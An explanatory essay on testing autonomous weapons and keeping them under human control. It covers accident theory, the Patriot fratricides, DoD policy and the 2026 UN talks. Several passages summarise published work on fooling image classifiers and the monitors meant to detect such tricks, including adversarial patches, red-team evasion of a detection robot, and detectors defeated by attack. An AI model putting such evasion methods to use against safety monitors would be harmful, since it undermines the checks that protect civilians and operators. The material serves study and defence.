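Shared flaws have a single cause, so a good enough test might find them. Charles Perrow's theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) is mainly about accidents with several small causes. He blamed them on complex interactions, which designers did not plan and operators can't easily see, combined with tight coupling, which leaves little time to step in.

His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps that normally supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water for eight minutes. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck. A control room light showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Misleading readings from other instruments made them think the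 reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these faults was minor by itself.

An autonomous weapon could fail in a similar way even if every component had passed its own test. Suppose a jammer blocks satellite navigation and a drone correctly switches to matching its camera image against a map. Shelling has changed the ground since the map was made, so the drone accepts a wrong match. It then misjudges its own position and misplaces the areas it must not attack. Its operators don't notice because the jammer has also cut their link to the drone.

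Testers cannot list every combination of minor faults or try every group of interacting systems, and the order and timing of the faults can also matter. Engineers can add safety devices, but Perrow pointed out that these also have faults and interact with the rest of the system.

A serious weakness of Perrow's theory is that there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that its main ideas are poorly defined and that it explains very few accidents. Perrow himself attributed several famous disasters, including Chernobyl, mainly to ordinary mismanagement. Any event with a probability above zero will happen eventually, so an "inevitable" accident could be expected next year or in ten thousand years. The theory gives a good reason to doubt a list of tested failures, but it can't predict how often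 a particular weapon will fail. It also explains little about simple weapons, which Scharre thinks users may be able to manage in limited, controlled settings.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked why some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with so few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. They found constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes and a willingness to let junior people act, so that even a low-ranking sailor on a carrier can stop a landing.

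From 1915 to 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, the navy created SUBSAFE, a strict programme for certifying the parts that keep water out and let a flooding submarine surface. It has since lost one submarine outside combat, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Other improvements to submarines probably contributed, but the record is evidence against the idea that serious accidents will keep happening whatever people do.

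The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, and this seemed to favour the Berkeley researchers, but Sagan found many dangerous near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to an airfield in Wisconsin, where faulty wiring made it sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

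The Berkeley researchers' reply is weaker when there is an enemy, for three reasons. Reliable organisations learn by repeating nearly the same operation thousands of times, but an army gets few chances to practise against an enemy's newest methods. An enemy who sees that one trick no longer works will also look for another, whereas water pressure doesn't increase when engineers improve a weld. Finally, an aircraft carrier can suspend landings in bad weather, but a force under attack may have to keep using a weapon it has begun to doubt.

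These organisations' habits would still help, because an army that reports failures honestly and corrects them within weeks will do better than one that hides them. But SUBSAFE's record is evidence about accidents at sea, and it does not justify expecting the same success against an enemy who is trying to cause failures.

### What the remedies guarantee

Simulation lets testers run far more trials than they could with real weapons and concentrate on dangerous situations. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car. If those drivers cut in 100 times as often as real ones, each resulting crash counted as a hundredth of a crash. With this correction, the researchers could estimate the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulation.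 However, the correction works only if testers know how often each situation really occurs. Traffic records can supply that for roads, but no such records exist for a future war, so a simulation's results are guaranteed only for the conditions its builders described.

Red teams try to make a system fail by looking for whatever its builders left out. Phil Root, a DARPA official, described one such exercise in an interview for the book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect approaching people by watching marines walk around. The marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

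Red teams also test claims that a defence works. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences against adversarial examples, all of which had done well in their inventors' tests. They completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh. A red team can prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the defence works. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to attempted attacks, because attackers don't choose their methods at random and the next team may have a better idea.

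Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data, with their correct labels. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on a standard set of small photographs. A strong attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.2% to 3.5%. An adversarially trained network scored 45.8% under the same attack and 87.3% on unaltered photographs. This is a large improvement for a moderate loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs, but it doesn't guarantee how the network would perform under other attacks. The researchers had also limited how much the attacker could change each pixel.

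Certified robustness is the only one of these remedies that comes with a mathematical guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made many copies of an image, added random noise to each and let the network vote on the label. If the winning label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes, which must be more than half, no change to the image smaller than

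$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. With $\sigma=0.25$ and 97.7% of the votes, $R$ is 0.5. Since the method has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample, there is also a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

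On a large collection of photographs, 49% of the images were both correctly labelled and certified up to a radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a photograph, would alter each by only about a third of one brightness step out of 255. A sticker covering 50 by 50 pixels that changed each number by 30% of its range would make a change about 50 times larger than that radius. Other methods certify images against stickers of limited size, but both kinds of certificate cover only the changes they are defined for, which don't include snow, an unusual viewing angle or a well-made dummy tank. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is right, because a network can be consistently wrong about an image.

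Monitoring during use has to recognise conditions that the tests missed. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) developed ODIN, a monitor that flags images unlike the training data. In one experiment, they set it to accept 95% of familiar images, and it wrongly accepted 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for an earlier method. At that setting, a weapon would still raise 500 needless warnings for every 10,000 familiar objects. The unfamiliar images in the experiment were also not designed to deceive the monitor. Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated them all. A monitor can considerably reduce accidental failures, but an enemy who knows about it can try to deceive both the monitor and the weapon's recognition program.

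Retesting after updates can show that a weapon still passes the tests it passed before. It would have caught the detector that further training made worse on images taken from the ground. It can't catch a new fault that no test covers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An automatic checker had approved the file because of a bug in the checker. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then the computers had crashed.

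The company later said that it would release such files in stages. An army that updated 50 of its 1,000 weapons first would limit an obvious fault to those 50. Staged release would not help against a flaw that stays hidden until the enemy triggers it, and it would leave the other 950 weapons for longer with the flaw that the update was meant to fix.

### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA began GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019 to develop defences against adversarial examples and better ways of testing them. The program has mostly published tools for researchers, including Armory, which runs attacks and defences under the same conditions, and contributions to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM had started. Sharing a set of strong attacks makes it harder for inventors to overrate their own defences, the problem that Athalye and colleagues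 exposed.

GARD also published APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, taken from different distances and angles and in varied light. The patches were designed to make three well-known detectors report objects that weren't there. The researchers concluded that it is very hard for attackers to keep patches effective in uncontrolled settings, though some still worked, occasionally even on a detector other than the one they were made for. Programs that searched for the patches often found them. These results are encouraging for defenders, but the patches were not designed to evade such programs.

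The newer SABER programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is meant to test complete military systems. DARPA plans to build a model red team that can attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in operational exercises, using altered objects, poisoned data and electronic warfare. This would fill an important gap, since most published attacks target a single network on a computer. DARPA's public description contains aims but no measured results.

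### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who use practicable countermeasures. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get new instructions. After a software change, testers must check that the weapon's safety features still work, using automated tests where feasible, and must test any new operating state.

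A test with fixed targets and no jamming would clearly not meet this standard. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. It calls for making failures as unlikely and harmless as possible, so officials have to judge how much evidence is enough. They also have to decide how freely the opposing side in a test may adapt.

The last known revision of the 2012 directive dates from 25 January 2023. Garamone's official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), said that the directive's core had not changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered another update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline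 Procurement* (2026), so the update was due by about 3 September.

The Pentagon seems to have missed the deadline for revising its 2023 directive. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian news report based on the Washington Post, says that officials were still revising the directive after UN talks in Geneva in early September. The 2023 version was therefore probably still in force then. At the same talks, the United States and Russia succeeded in removing from a draft international agreement a requirement that autonomous weapons work predictably and safely. That is a reason to check whether the new directive keeps the testing rules, though it doesn't show what the directive will contain.

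### Who does the testing

Demanding rules need people to apply them, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, has lost many of its positions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. The number had recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to a GAO finding reported by Military Times. The office's list of programmes to oversee fell from 265 to 173 in a year, but positions fell faster, so there are now nearly four programmes per civilian position instead of about two. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests or being cancelled.

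Staff told GAO that they now handled weapons outside their background and lacked expertise in electronic warfare, one of the main requirements for testing an autonomous weapon realistically. The office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster route to the field. GAO found a greater risk of undetected faults, but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with one.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that readers now need a Defense Department access card to open annual reports that had been public for years. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable, but publication also pressures the armed forces to fix the problems that tests reveal. In its review of the Patriot,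 the Defense Science Board wrote that exercises had repeatedly shown problems with the system for identifying friendly aircraft, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed them.

Testing of autonomous weapons is moving closer to the people who want to field them. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created in September 2026, is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a single task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Its testers may understand combat better than those in a distant office would, but they will have more reason to want a weapon to pass.

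The project's leaders wrote in October that the choice of systems to expand would depend on competitions, exercises and combat performance, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. Combat provides the realistic conditions and adaptive enemy that test ranges lack. But failures are hard to count in combat, because investigators often can't learn what went wrong with a lost drone, and nobody may discover that it attacked the wrong vehicle. Success in one campaign is also weak evidence of success in the next, since the enemy will have observed how the systems performed.

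The Pentagon is also trying to reduce repeated testing. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a new instruction that connects operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and deliver software. This could make retesting after updates much more regular, at least for faults automatic tests can detect.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo on counter-drone systems bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also use relevant test results from other agencies to speed up approval. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is fair because troops may die waiting for a working defence. The policy's safety depends largely on what officials count as a material change. They will readily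 notice a new warhead, but they may not see a new enemy decoy as a change because the weapon itself is the same.

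## Human control of weapons that cannot be fully predicted

Testing cannot cover every condition of a war, so armies also rely on people to prevent or stop an autonomous weapon's mistakes. Many governments and campaigners want rules that guarantee meaningful human control, which means that people know enough about each use of force, and have enough influence over it, to prevent unlawful harm and answer for any that occurs. They disagree about whether control before launch is enough or people must also be able to intervene afterwards.

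### What control needs at each stage

Before activation, people control an autonomous weapon by choosing where, when and against what to use it, which requires a good forecast of what it will encounter and how it will react. While it operates, they can supervise it if they have a working link, accurate information and enough time. After a failure, they need a way to stop the weapon and to keep others of the same type from repeating the mistake. An enemy can interfere with control at each of these stages.

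| Stage | What people need | What an enemy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before activation | A forecast that stays true until the attack | Bring in decoys after launch, or wait for conditions in which the weapon does badly |
| During operation | A link, accurate information and time | Jam the link, falsify status reports, or attack too fast for anyone to check |
| After a failure | An order the weapon will obey, or a limit that stops it without one | Block the order, or tamper with the software that carries it out |

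Strong control at one stage can make up for weak control at another. A weapon that hunts submarines for an hour in an area with no other vessels may need little supervision, because the forecast will probably be right. The forecast is poor over a town, so supervision matters much more there. But jamming weakens control at both the second and third stages, which leaves operators with only the decision they made before launch.

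Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon should do when it loses contact. If it stops attacking, an enemy can disable it with a jammer, but if it continues, it attacks without human supervision. A compromise is to let the weapon finish an attack that a person has already approved but not start another. This would keep most of the benefit that Ukrainian forces get from terminal guidance, though it would rule out long autonomous searches in jammed areas.

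A link is also of little use to people who don't understand what the machine is doing. Scharre gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They recognised the sensor failure within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was flying normally, but then misread the aircraft's behaviour and stalled it. All 228 people on board died. An operator who took over a weapon during a battle might have even less time to understand what it was doing.

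### Damage potential

Scharre's term for the harm a failing weapon could do before anyone corrects it is damage potential. It depends on the weapon's power, surroundings, range, rate of attack and ammunition, and on the delay before a person can intervene. A simple version counts only engagements. Let $\tau$ be the time between engagements and $M$ the number of engagements the weapon has ammunition for. Let $T$ be the time until people regain control or the weapon's fuel runs out. The largest possible number of wrong engagements is then

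$$N=\min\left(\frac{T}{\tau},\,M\right)$$

If a drone attacks every 30 seconds and its operators need five minutes to stop it, it could carry out ten mistaken attacks in that time. The table gives variations of this example for a drone with four hours of fuel.

| Time operators need to stop it | Ammunition for | Most wrong engagements | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 engagements | 2 | The operators |
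| 5 minutes | 20 engagements | 10 | The operators |
| 15 minutes | 20 engagements | 20 | Ammunition |
| No link | 20 engagements | 20 | Ammunition |
| No link | 1,000 engagements | 480 | Endurance |
| No link | 1 engagement | 1 | Ammunition |

The third and fourth rows give the same result, so having a slow supervisor may limit the damage no more than having none. Such long delays are plausible. An operator who watched 20 drones in turn, for three minutes each, would take nearly half an hour on average to return to the one that had failed. By then it could have fired all of its 20 missiles. Scharre says that a driver who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car in fast, dense traffic has "merely the illusion of control".

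He also considers the damage that all weapons of one type could do together, because they probably share the same flaw. If 50 of these drones failed together and one order stopped them all after five minutes, they could make 500 wrong engagements. If operators stopped the first drone after five minutes and then needed another minute for each of the rest, the drones could make 970 of a possible 1,000 wrong engagements. A single stop order for a whole fleet is therefore very valuable, but the enemy would need to block or forge only that one order.

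Damage potential is an upper limit rather than a forecast, since most failures would end sooner or affect only some targets. Counting engagements also ignores their severity. Scharre notes that a weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more dangerous than one with a taser, and a single wrong attack during a crisis could start a war. Still, commanders can calculate this limit without knowing what will go wrong, so it is useful when failures are hard to predict.

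### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot missile system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crew can require a human order for each shot or let it fire automatically unless someone intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, there were 11 Patriot engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of these successful and the ninth probably successful. In the other two, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

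The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. As it descended, a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found several problems. The classification criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not answer the radio query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure. The battery also lacked the codes for a backup query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them.

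The crew had about a minute to decide whether a missile was heading for their own radar, and they fired. They had trained to recognise general threats but not false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could choose whether to fire, but almost all their information came from the system that had misclassified the aircraft.

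A few days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy air defence system and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* identifies interference between radars as a likely source of the false track. According to the book, commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby to prevent them from firing by themselves. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

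The operators contributed to both losses. The first crew accepted a wrong classification, and the second unit did not foresee what the system would do in the mode they had left it in. The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators a larger role in running the system.

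Friendly aircraft made up 18% of the targets Patriot engaged, yet the batteries shot down only two aircraft in a campaign with up to 41,000 sorties. The low number of losses per sortie is reassuring to a pilot deciding whether to fly. But crews should have recognized from the 18% share that a target on their screen had a substantial chance of being friendly, particularly if it did not behave like a ballistic missile.

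Scharre also sees the case as showing the value of people as a fail-safe. They did not prevent either shootdown, but each incident destroyed only one aircraft, and commanders could then change the settings, procedures and orders for every battery. A fully autonomous Patriot that nobody could reach might have kept attacking friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. Human intervention could still fail, since the precaution taken after the first loss did not prevent the second. The Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but the main fighting ended within weeks, so this is weak evidence that the later changes solved the problem.

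### Automation bias

The crew's mistake in the Tornado incident fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Many users also followed the aid's wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

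Operators can come to trust a weapon's proposals for sensible reasons. If the proposals are right 99% of the time, an operator who approves all of them will usually be correct, will work faster than a careful colleague, and may go months without learning of an error. But an enemy can cause the weapon to make many wrong proposals at once, perhaps by using a new decoy, and the operator's past experience will then be a poor guide to whether the proposals are right.

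Time pressure makes human control harder. If a weapon proposes a target every ten seconds and a proper check takes 30, the operator can properly check only one in three. Requiring approval for every attack therefore does not guarantee that the operator judges each target independently. It might help to give operators a second source of information, have them practise with false alarms, and require the weapon to wait when nobody answers.

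People can also be wrong when the machine is right. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Adding a person does not always make a weapon safer, which is a good reason to combine human and machine checks.

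### Limits on how a weapon may be used

Commanders can restrict a weapon in advance if supervision may fail. The first four limits in the table reduce what the weapon can do, automatic deactivation enforces such limits, and the last two keep a person involved in each attack.

| Limit | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Fewer objects to confuse with targets | False navigation signals can move the boundary |
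| Duration | Less time for conditions to change | The enemy can hide until the time is up |
| Target type | Whole classes of object become off limits | Decoys and disguises |
| Number of engagements | Directly lowers damage potential | The enemy can use up the allowance with decoys |
| Automatic deactivation | Works without a link | May trigger too early, or fail |
| Human veto | A person can stop a mistake | Needs a link and quick attention |
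| Human approval | No attack without a person's consent | Needs a link, and people may approve without checking |

Suppose objects that a weapon could mistake for targets appear at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour, and the weapon attacks 5% of them. Over 100 square kilometres and six hours, it would on average encounter 12 such objects and make 0.6 wrong attacks. Limiting it to 25 square kilometres and one hour would reduce the average to 0.025 wrong attacks, with no improvement in the software.

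If real targets were spread as evenly, the weapon would also find only one twenty-fourth as many, so the same share of its attacks would be wrong. Limits on area and time help most when commanders use them to pick a place with many targets and few civilians. A forecast is also more likely to stay accurate for one hour than for six.

Limits on target type can exclude the hardest decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. In a working paper on a future treaty, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military however they are used. A bus carrying troops is a legitimate target only because of its use, which a sensor may not be able to detect. The rule wouldn't protect a tank crew trying to surrender, or the owner of a tractor that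 the recogniser mistook for a tank.

Limiting the number of engagements is the most direct way to reduce a weapon's damage potential. If the drone in the earlier example had to stop after three attacks and wait for permission to continue, it could make at most three wrong engagements instead of ten, even without a communications link. Such a limit suits weapons that search for targets better than those that defend against sudden attacks, because a ship facing 20 incoming missiles could not wait for permission after engaging three.

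The law on landmines provides a precedent for automatic deactivation. A 1996 protocol requires that at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. States have therefore agreed on a numerical standard for a weapon that nobody supervises. However, a timer is much easier to test than a target-recognition system, because its performance does not depend on what the enemy puts in front of it.

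### Five levels of human control

In a 2021 article, Amoroso and Tamburrini combine these ideas into a five-level model adapted from work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The examples are weapons described earlier.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the target, selects it and starts the attack | A piloted FPV drone |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | A targeting program that offers several options |
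| 3 | Approves or rejects the program's choice | Super aEgis II in supervised mode |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's choice | Iron Dome |
| 5 | Sets the mission, then has no further part | Harpy |

Under the American definition, weapons at the last two levels are autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require one of the first two levels by default and allow the others only as exceptions that states had agreed on. For example, a human veto could be enough for defences against incoming projectiles. They want people to stop malfunctions from harming civilians, be answerable for violations, and ensure that a moral agent makes any decision to kill.

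The level of human control a weapon needs depends on its mission, surroundings and abilities. Some argue that weapons that loiter, learn or swarm need more control, because each of these abilities makes them harder to predict. Conditions have more time to change while a weapon loiters. A weapon that learns may behave differently in use than it did when engineers tested it. In a swarm, the weapons also react to one another.

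The model's main advantage is that it treats Iron Dome and Harpy differently, although both are autonomous. Its main difficulty is that the weapons that most need control are often the least likely to keep a link. Armies want loitering weapons partly for heavily jammed areas, where a strict version of the model would rule them out. Ruling them out may be right near civilians but is harder to defend over empty desert, so the exceptions would matter a great deal, and states would have to negotiate each one.

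### The Dutch argument for control at the planning stage

In 2015, two bodies that advise the Dutch government argued that people can exercise meaningful control before launch, through a "wider loop" of decisions around the weapon's own cycle. In this loop, people write the target criteria, study the area, consider the risk to civilians, select the weapon and decide to launch it. Armies already use shells and missiles that nobody can recall, and few people consider these out of human control.

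The comparison with artillery works best for short flights. A gunner chooses the point where a shell should land, and the shell reaches it in a minute or so. Someone who launches a loitering weapon for nine hours chooses only a class of target and an area, so much more depends on forecasting what will happen there during the flight. Control at the planning stage is therefore convincing only with tight limits on time and place. It is weakest against the surprises that an enemy tries to create after launch.

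Defenders of the Dutch approach can reply that strict requirements for human control amount to a ban. If meaningful control requires a person to approve every target, no autonomous weapon can comply, including a missile defence that must react within seconds. This is true of the strictest rule, but the Red Cross and many governments propose banning only some autonomous weapons and restricting the others.

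The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch raised the same issue as chairman of the UN talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that he asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several states wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control". That phrase is compatible with the Dutch view, because people could decide that planning is enough in some contexts.

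### What unpredictability means for the law

The law of war places its duties on people, not machines. The principle of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military targets, and it forbids weapons whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Occasional errors do not make a weapon unlawful, since soldiers also make mistakes and shells also miss, and the law sets no maximum error rate. But users need to know enough about a weapon to direct it. A commander who knows that a weapon wrongly attacks 5% of lorries can keep it away from roads. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 40%, the commander has no sound basis for that decision.

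Distinction is especially hard when a target's status changes. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, warns that autonomous weapons may miss the contextual signals people use to recognize who is still fighting. An army could avoid part of this problem by using these weapons only against uncrewed objects, such as incoming missiles.

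The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. Nobody can cancel an attack by a weapon that has no communications link once it has been launched. One reading of the rule is that cancellation is then no longer feasible, as with a shell. Another is that the commander should have chosen a recallable weapon if one was available. The second reading seems stronger for a flight of several hours, because the commander could expect conditions to change.

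How often someone must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain also depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a weapon strikes ten targets over six hours. If the whole mission is a single attack, the commander can make that judgement once, before launch. If each strike is a separate attack, someone should make it ten times, but nobody is there to do so. The choice between these readings matters less when the weapon's area, time and number of engagements are limited, because one judgement can reasonably cover a few similar strikes in the same place.

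A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can do this properly only if they know how the weapon will normally behave, so a weapon that learns or receives frequent updates may need repeated reviews. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, but the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

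Unpredictability can also make it harder to punish anyone for harm to civilians. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon to attack civilians commits a war crime, but one who reasonably expected it to attack only tanks may not be guilty of one, even if civilians suffer the same harm. Clear limits also help with this, because investigators can check whether the commander set them and whether the weapon stayed within them.

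### The negotiating text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) drafted possible elements of an agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, included limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements, as well as ways to deactivate a weapon.

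The July 2026 draft prohibited using these weapons when people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, according to a working paper by the ICRC (2026). Another paragraph required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC considered that the two provisions together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

The experts adopted a final text on the night of 4–5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war. But the United States, Russia and others insisted on changes, and the final version dropped predictability and the related requirements, along with references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons.

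Some of the idea of predictability remained. A week later, In den Bosch told delegates that the text's measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Understanding the anticipated effects is a weaker requirement than predictability, though, because a commander could understand forecasts that are often wrong.

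The text offers a common description of the weapons. In a United Nations transcript from the final day of the experts' talks, In den Bosch explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. It also distinguishes a particular group of targets that people have identified from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. A munition sent to attack one known tank column could therefore fall outside the description, while one that searches an area for any tank would fall within it.

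Delegations disagree about how much the text requires. Türkiye stated that the text's references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise control. France wanted more work on tests, on legal reviews of modified weapons, and on whether a weapon may change the limits of its own mission. The United States agreed that these legal reviews needed further discussion.

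### What the 2026 review conference decided

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The proposal did not get consensus. The table compares the main states' positions during the year.

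| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposed binding rules and proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines |
| Russia | Saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control |
| Israel | Opposed binding rules |
| China | Supported developing rules under the convention, with a mandate acceptable to all |
| India | Wanted further discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology |
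| United Kingdom | Wanted a new mandate with broad support |
| France | Favoured negotiations but was ready to compromise on the mandate |
| Türkiye | Opposed using the expert group's work as a step towards a binding treaty |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico | Wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty |

Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than most of these states, also supported or was willing to accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). So a government that uses such technology in a war may still accept rules on it.

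The parties agreed to spend two years working on an instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding. The expert group will recommend its legal form. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

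Counts of the treaty's supporters differ because they measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that wanted to move to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). That total must include states outside the convention, since the convention has 128 parties and some of them are opposed. By either count, the treaty has many supporters, but they cannot outvote a state that objects.

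The convention's members agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers in 1995. Its talks on landmines disappointed many governments, which then negotiated a separate treaty that the United States never joined. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could set stricter rules sooner, but the United States and Russia would probably not accept it. In September, South Africa, which wants to negotiate binding rules, and South Korea warned against splitting the talks between several forums. Switzerland regretted that the experts had dropped some elements it considered central, and wanted the next round of talks to return to them.
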